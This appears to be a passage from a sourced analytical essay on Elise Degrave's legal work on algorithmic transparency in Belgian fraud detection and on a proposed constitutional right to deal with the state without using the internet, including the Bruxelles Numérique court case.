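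The scandal shows how much damage a risk score can do when officials stop questioning it, but not that this is happening in Belgium, where inspectors are supposed to verify each suspicion before anyone pays. Degrave has written that the foreign scandals involved the same type of algorithm as OASIS, but she can't really know that if the Belgian algorithms are secret. Based on the interviews, Simonofski and colleagues fear that, with fewer staff and quotas to meet, inspectors could come to trust the machine without thinking.

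The case of SyRI, a Dutch system that combined 17 categories of data to detect social fraud, helps Degrave more. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The court accepted that the state should use new technology against fraud, but objected that the law gave citizens too few safeguards, partly because nobody could verify the risk model or check whether it had discriminatory effects. Degrave can therefore argue that secrecy is unlawful in itself, without first proving discrimination. The ruling doesn't bind Belgian courts, but it rests on the European Convention on Human Rights, which they must follow.

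There are also differences. The Dutch authorities used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods or those with many migrants, whereas OASIS mostly ranks firms.

### Opening up the algorithms

In April 2023 a woman asked the NSSO for a copy of the algorithms in OASIS and its successor, the Big Data Analytics Platform (BDAP). The NSSO refused, arguing that employers in high-risk sectors could learn to hide the behaviour its formulas treat as a sign of fraud, and that the state would then lose contributions.

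In an opinion of 13 July 2023, the federal CADA found this explanation insufficient. Degrave (2023) reports in *Transparence des algorithmes du secteur public* that the commission said the right of access applied in principle. The NSSO could invoke the state's financial interest, but it had to show concretely how disclosure would cause harm. Otherwise any authority could refuse to disclose any formula. The right of access also includes a right to an explanation, which matters more to most people than the mathematics. Degrave welcomed the opinion, but as far as she knew when she wrote her note that November, the NSSO had not acted on it.

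The fear that fraudsters will adapt is reasonable, because a firm that knows the exact threshold for an alarm can stay just below it. But the European factsheet already names several warning signs, so disclosing some information seems unlikely to ruin the system. The authority could publish the purpose and the types of data and keep the thresholds secret. The access law also requires it to release the parts of a document that no exception covers.

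Degrave also replies that the signs of fraud should follow from the law anyway. This seems hasty, because a law can define undeclared work without listing every clue that should make an inspector suspicious. She has a better question about who chooses the clues. She found that the state had awarded the BDAP contract to the consultancy Deloitte for 6.75 million euros, and asked whether the consultants were defining them. The NSSO also said that it had no impact assessment for either tool, although Degrave argues that the GDPR requires one for this kind of profiling.

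Degrave wants each authority to publish an "identity card" for every algorithm, so that citizens don't have to make individual requests. The card would give the algorithm's name, purpose, legal basis and creators, any political instructions behind it, the data it uses and how it works. Her 2023 note adds the formula to this list. Amsterdam already has a public register of algorithms, and the French Community in Belgium explains online how its algorithm allocates places in secondary schools.

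People would learn from an identity card that an algorithm exists and roughly what it does. The card would not necessarily reveal discrimination, because apparently neutral criteria can affect one group much more than another. Someone has to examine the results to detect that, which makes Degrave's proposal for a supervisory body important. She compares the body to AFSCA, the Belgian food safety agency, and in 2015 she had already called for an independent authority to check profiling before and during its use. The body could also inspect the thresholds without publishing them, which would answer much of the NSSO's objection.

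Belgian politicians have taken up parts of this. A bill of April 2021 would have given people the characteristics of any algorithm used in an administrative decision about them. In February 2023 the Senate voted for a resolution in favour of a supervisory authority for algorithms, and an amendment of June 2023 would have made federal bodies publish a document explaining which algorithms they use. Degrave liked the amendment but wanted it to define which decisions "affect" a citizen and to drop its reference to AI, since many algorithms are not AI.

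### Artificial intelligence and the law in late 2026

Degrave's more recent work connects these problems to the wider debate on AI. In 2025 she published an eight-page article on AI and social justice in the *Revue française de droit administratif*, covering recent Belgian case law and legislation. The University of Namur also lists her, with Antoinette Rouvroy and Yves Poullet, under an April 2023 press item on the open letter "We are not ready for manipulative AI – urgent need for action". The entry describes the item as expert comment and does not establish that she wrote or signed the letter.

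In autumn 2025 Degrave was still calling for the state to be required to publish algorithm identity cards, so Belgian reforms had not yet met this demand. As of late 2026, a person who wants to see a federal algorithm can rely on the constitutional right of access to administrative documents, and on the GDPR where personal data are involved. The CADA's opinion strengthens such a request but does not bind the authority.

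The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires public bodies to assess the impact of high-risk AI on fundamental rights before using it, and to register its use. High-risk AI includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Article 111 sets a deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using.

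OASIS may not fall under these rules. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which is close to how officials describe the OASIS alarms. It is also doubtful that a system for selecting employers for inspection belongs in the high-risk category on benefits. The algorithms that Degrave has spent years trying to see could therefore remain secret if Belgium relied on the AI Act alone. This supports her view that a Belgian transparency law should cover algorithms of every kind.

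## The right not to use the internet

Degrave's short paperback *L'État numérique et les droits humains* ("The digital state and human rights"; Académie royale de Belgique, 2024) covers both the back office and the front office of digital government. The back office includes fraud-detection algorithms, which few people knowingly encounter. The front office includes the public offices that steer people to their websites, which nearly everyone has dealt with. For the front office, Degrave proposes a new constitutional right to deal with the state without a screen.

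*Politicizing the Digital World* (Degrave, 2025), an English presentation of the book, starts with schools that accept enrolments only online and a night shelter in Liège where homeless people had to scan a QR code. According to the headline of the news report she cites, people could also reach the shelter by telephone. People without a smartphone therefore had another way in, but they could not simply turn up at the door.

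Degrave objects that citizens using a government website have to do work that trained officials used to do, and are held responsible for the mistakes. Degrave (2023), in *Justice sociale et services publics numériques*, gives the example of Brussels renovation grants, for which applicants have to tick boxes about their income, their dependants and whether they became co-owners by choice or by chance. Someone at the Brussels ombuds service told her that a wrong tick is very hard to correct and that applicants can lose the grant because of it.

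The King Baudouin Foundation, a Belgian charity, publishes the commonly cited figures on digital exclusion. In 2023 it classed 40% of people aged 16 to 74 as digitally vulnerable: 5% did not use the internet and 35% had weak digital skills. The Brussels Times' *'Things are moving too fast'* gives 46% for 2021 and 40% for 2019, so the share had returned to its pre-pandemic level by 2023. Degrave's 2023 article used the 46% figure, describing it as nearly one Belgian in two, but that figure is now out of date.

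"Vulnerable" is also a broad label, since most of these people do go online and not all of them are old. About a third of people aged 16 to 24 had weak digital skills in 2021, because knowing how to use social media on a phone doesn't help much with an official form. Roughly one adult in ten in Wallonia and Brussels has trouble reading or writing, which makes any website difficult to use.

Degrave points out that the people who find websites hardest to use often need them most. Someone with a steady job may contact the state only for an identity card and a tax return. Someone who relies on benefits and social housing has to contact the state all the time, and is less likely to own a suitable computer or have a colleague in IT to ask. Some people give up and never receive money they are entitled to.

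### The argument from the Constitution

Articles 10 and 11 of the Constitution guarantee equality and forbid discrimination. An online-only procedure looks neutral because everyone gets the same form, but it particularly disadvantages people who are poor, elderly or disabled. This is indirect discrimination, which is unlawful unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

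The Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2004. Parliament had replaced the printed official gazette, the *Moniteur belge*, with a website and kept only three paper copies. The Court annulled the change because many people would lose effective access to the laws that bound them. Parliament then added a free telephone line to help people find a text and order a copy at cost price. The Court accepted this version in 2007, according to Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck's *Human rights and digital divide*. Equality therefore required the state to help people who could not use the website, but not to restore the printed gazette for people who preferred it.

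Article 23 protects a life in keeping with human dignity, including social security, health care and decent housing. People who can apply for social housing only through a website they cannot use have a legal right that they cannot exercise. Degrave also invokes the standstill rule, under which a legislature may not significantly reduce existing protection without a reasonable justification. She asks what could justify compulsory online procedures. The obvious justifications are lower costs and faster service, and even a 2023 resolution of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which she quotes in support, accepts these as legitimate aims, provided that nobody loses access. The dispute is over whether the state needs to close its counters to achieve them.

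Article 22ter, added in 2021, gives disabled people a right to full inclusion and reasonable accommodation. In September 2021, disability associations said that 95% of Belgian public-service websites did not meet the accessibility requirements of EU law. Degrave asked the responsible ministry several times for its view and for newer figures, without success, so she relied on the associations' figures.

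She also cites the "scan cars" that check parking in Brussels. They read number plates but cannot recognise a disabled person's parking card, so the parking agency pursued people for charges they did not owe. In May 2022 a Brussels court found that this was indirect discrimination under anti-discrimination legislation, which shows that ordinary law can already deal with some of these problems.

Degrave lists Article 24, on education, in her 2025 texts but says little about how it applies. The Council of State explained this better in an August 2022 opinion, which Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck discuss. The opinion concerned a draft regulation that gave parents rights they could exercise only electronically. The Council said that equality in education required schools or guidance centres to offer parents a computer session and help with the procedure. It considered a written procedure better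 still, but did not insist on one.

### What a new right would add

Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck, who work with the legislation section of the Council of State but write in a personal capacity, conclude that Belgian constitutional law already contains part of a right not to use the internet. Degrave agrees that these articles are useful but objects that a computer session still leaves people dealing with a computer, when they may need to explain a complicated situation to an official because it fits none of the boxes.

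She also wants to protect people who can use the internet but would rather not. Some may want to keep their data private, and others may want an official to check their papers on the spot. The title of Degrave and Brotcorne (2024), *Numérisation des services publics, pour le droit de choisir*, refers to this right to choose. Degrave compares the right not to use the internet with workers' right to disconnect after hours and with a proposal to require businesses to accept cash.

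This is the most disputable part of her proposal, because it is not obvious that taxpayers should pay for a counter for someone who could easily use the website. Perhaps the best reply is that the counter has to stay open for people who need it, and making every visitor prove that they can't use a computer would be humiliating and a waste of time.

Existing law may also protect choice somewhat better than Degrave suggests. By her own account, the right to privacy lets people ask their municipality a simple question without giving their name, although the unemployment office's online contact form requires a National Register number. The state needs people's express consent before it sends their official mail to its electronic mailbox, the eBox, and they can withdraw that consent at any time.

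Degrave's strongest reason for amending the Constitution is that it would bind every legislature in the country, while any ordinary law can easily be overridden by a later one. The existing protections are ordinary laws. The federal Code of Economic Law provides that nobody can be forced to perform a legal act electronically, and decrees of 2014 in Wallonia and the French Community protect people in their dealings with public authorities. Degrave again argues for a constitutional right rather than ordinary legislation in *Digitalisation of public services in Belgium* (2025), a chapter in a book on the right not to use the internet.

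Her preferred wording would add to Article 23 a right to access the internet and a right not to use it, both for exercising one's rights and for meeting one's obligations. Pairing them makes sense because, as Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck warn, a right to stay offline without the right of access could leave people permanently dependent on assistance, when many would like to learn.

Degrave also suggests amending Article 19 to protect the expression of opinions in any form. She builds on Dariusz Kloza, a legal researcher who derived a right not to use the internet partly from freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. This seems a weaker basis for the right, as it is hard to see how a freedom to express opinions would oblige a housing office to keep an in-person counter.

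Article 23 has a drawback too, because it leaves legislatures to decide the conditions for exercising the rights it lists. Legislatures would still have to settle the number, location and opening hours of counters. Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck think the new right would achieve little without such legislation. They also think Belgium's governments would have to cooperate to reduce the digital divide, since none has all the necessary powers.

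### Does any law require a screen?

Degrave writes that "no law requires the use of a screen to exercise one's rights". This is broadly right as a general rule for private individuals, but it is too absolute. The provisions she relies on apply only where no other law provides otherwise, and governments draft exceptions. In 2023, for instance, a Walloon draft decree would have required cat owners to register their animals in an electronic database. The Council of State asked for a paper procedure or, at the very least, specific assistance.

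Businesses already have such duties. They normally have to file their VAT returns electronically, although those without the necessary equipment can use paper, and since January 2026 most have had to send one another electronic invoices. Degrave's sentence is about rights, so these obligations don't strictly contradict it, but her proposed amendment covers obligations too. Read literally, it would let a self-employed plumber refuse to file online. Limiting the right to natural persons would still cover the plumber, and it would leave out some people who need help, since the Council of State has observed that the person running a very small company may also have poor digital skills. Degrave would need either an exception for professional duties or a good argument for including them.

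She also reasons that digital technology would be mandatory if it were truly indispensable. That doesn't follow, because something can become almost unavoidable without any law requiring it, as her own examples of "nudging" show. In 2025, people who filed their tax return online had until 15 July, while those who used paper had until 30 June. People queue for hours at a counter beneath posters advertising the website, and others telephone and hear a recording that says they are nineteenth in line and promotes the website.

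"Nudge" understates some of these practices, since a nudge is supposed to leave the other option easy to take. The tax deadline is the mildest case, and an administration might defend it because paper returns take longer to process. A long queue is harder to defend, although it may result from too few staff rather than a deliberate policy, and Degrave does not show which. The cause makes little difference to the person waiting, and a right to a counter would be worth little without minimum standards of service.

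### The case for going online

Degrave accepts that digital government has benefits. Her best example is the social tariff, a reduced price for gas and electricity. Energy suppliers send their customer lists to the economy ministry, which matches the customers to their National Register numbers. The Crossroads Bank for Social Security then finds out who is entitled to the tariff, and the suppliers apply the discount. People who might never have applied get cheaper energy without filling in a form.

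But none of this requires citizens to use a screen. The exchange happens in the back office, and it works equally well if an official has typed in what a citizen said at a counter. For example, parents can report a birth in person, and the municipality enters it into the system. So although automatic benefits are a good reason to digitise the administration, they don't justify closing its counters.

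Cost is a better argument for closing counters. The electronic *Moniteur belge* was much cheaper than the printed one, and moving routine requests online probably saves staff time. Degrave replies that the state also has to pay for software, updates, repairs after cyberattacks, and helpers for people who get stuck. She is right to include these costs, but she gives no total, so it is unclear whether going online saves money overall. Keeping a counter, a telephone line and a postal service alongside a website also costs money.

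Part of the dispute comes from the phrase "100% online". The EU's target for 2030 is that all key public services should be available online, which still allows them to be offered at a counter. Degrave objects to services that are available *only* online. She says that regulating digital tools is not the same as opposing them, and compares the rules she wants to the highway code, without which drivers would sooner or later crash.

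### A crash test for digital tools

Degrave proposes that every digital tool should pass a "crash test" in three stages. The authority should ask why it wants the tool, then how the tool would work and whether it is proportionate, and finally whether a law provides for it. The last two stages apply the principles of her thesis, and she illustrates proportionality with Covid-19 tracing apps. The first stage is a useful addition because she thinks administrations often buy technology without a clear problem to solve.

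She gives the example of the digital school diary, which replaces the paper book where pupils write their homework. When she asks why a school wants one, she tends to hear that everyone is doing it, or that a consultant presented it. A better reason might be that parents could see homework and messages from home. The school would then have to check whether parents miss such messages now, and what the new system would cost.

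Next, the school should weigh the diary's benefits against its side effects. A child who opens a phone to look up a maths exercise may end up on Instagram, and parents will find it harder to limit screen time. Degrave doesn't give a verdict, but her test suggests a compromise. If the aim is to inform parents, the school can put its messages online and let the children keep a paper diary. Parents without internet access should get the messages on paper.

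Degrave does not apply the legal stage to the diary. The law would need to settle the same essential elements as for any state database, and also what the software company may do with the children's data. A separate law for every school's app would be excessive, so one general decree would have to cover them all. The French Community has legislated on a more sensitive tool, the digital file that records a pupil's school career and support. In June 2023, the Council of State found that some provisions in a draft on this file lacked an alternative for parents without internet access.

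Degrave addresses the test to policymakers, who often want the tool themselves. Her 2025 texts do not say who should check the policymakers' answers.

### Brussels and Wallonia

Degrave criticises Bruxelles Numérique more than any other law in this area. Bernard Clerfayt, then a Brussels minister, promoted it as a way to put all the region's administrative procedures online. Its stated aim was to make citizens' lives easier, according to The Brussels Times' *Digitalisation of Brussels public services fuels fears of citizens' exclusion*. The dispute was mainly about Article 13, on offline alternatives.

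In August 2023 the Council of State criticised a draft that let each authority choose between a physical reception and a telephone service, in addition to contact by post. It pointed out that people need a telephone to use a telephone service. It also wanted the law itself to specify the cost, minimum quality, opening hours and proximity of the alternatives.

By December the text mentioned a reception desk, a telephone service and contact by post, "or any other measure" that would allow people to complete the procedure. Flinker (2023), speaking for the adult literacy association Lire et Écrire, told a parliamentary committee that the draft did not clearly guarantee accessible counters and telephone services. The criticism was justified, because an authority could have argued that a help page counted as "any other measure".

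Supporters replied that the text had improved. In the plenary debate on 12 January 2024, summarised by Lire et Écrire (2024), Farida Tahar of the green party Ecolo said that the original version had contained no offline alternative, and she credited hundreds of associations with the change. Her party was in the governing majority, so she had an interest in presenting the result as a success, but the associations had clearly won a concession.

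Sources give several dates for the law. The heading of the Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 126/2025* (2025) dates the joint decree and ordinance to 25 January and 1 February 2024. The official gazette published the text on 21 February, which Degrave's autumn 2025 essay mistakenly gives as the date of adoption.

Opponents went to the Constitutional Court on 19 August 2024. Degrave counts 17 associations, while Lire et Écrire's *Vers l'annulation de l'ordonnance Bruxelles Numérique ?* counts 24 associations, umbrella bodies and trade unions. Her lower figure may leave out the unions and some of the other bodies.

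On 25 September 2025, the Court rejected the challenge on the condition that authorities keep a physical reception, a telephone service and contact by post, or offer an equivalent guarantee (Cour constitutionnelle, press release, *La Cour rejette le recours dirigé contre la législation bruxelloise*, 2025). The associations therefore still got much of the protection they wanted. Lire et Écrire (2025) acknowledged that the Court had found their arguments unfounded, but welcomed the ruling as a refusal of online-only administration.

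The ruling supports Degrave by confirming that offline access matters constitutionally, but it also weakens the case for a new article by showing that the existing Constitution can protect such access. The meaning of "equivalent" will probably cause further disputes. A judgment also does not by itself provide counter staff. Degrave wrote in 2025, citing the Brussels ombudswoman's annual report, that dealing with the region's administrations offline had become very difficult and sometimes impossible.

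Wallonia's decree of 21 November 2024 is clearer than the Brussels text. It guarantees a counter, a telephone service *and* contact by post, and according to Degrave it was the first Belgian law to guarantee all three explicitly. She greeted the "and" with a "cocorico", the French cock-crow of national pride, though she does not claim to have helped draft the decree. The Court's ruling has since narrowed the difference between the two regions, but people in Brussels still cannot rely on the text alone and have to know how the Court interpreted Article 13.

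### The proposal in 2026

Degrave presented her proposal to a wider public in *Le Soir* in April 2024, shortly before the federal elections. To amend the Belgian Constitution, parliament must first declare which articles are open to revision, and after elections the new parliament must approve any change by a two-thirds majority in both houses. The declaration published on 27 May 2024 opened Article 23 so that parliament could add a right to a universal communication service. Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck think this right could include a right not to use the internet. The parliament elected that June can therefore take up Degrave's idea, but as of late 2026 there is no record that it has adopted such an amendment.

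The federal government has been working on an ordinary law instead. It wants all federal procedures to be available digitally by 2030. The Brussels Times' *Citizens must also be able to physically contact government, says Minister* reports that Vanessa Matz, the minister for government modernisation, also wants to guarantee access through a counter, by telephone or by post at no extra cost. That guarantee would meet much of Degrave's demand, though a later parliament could repeal the law by a simple majority. If each administration can choose which of the three to provide, someone who needs a counter may only be offered the telephone.
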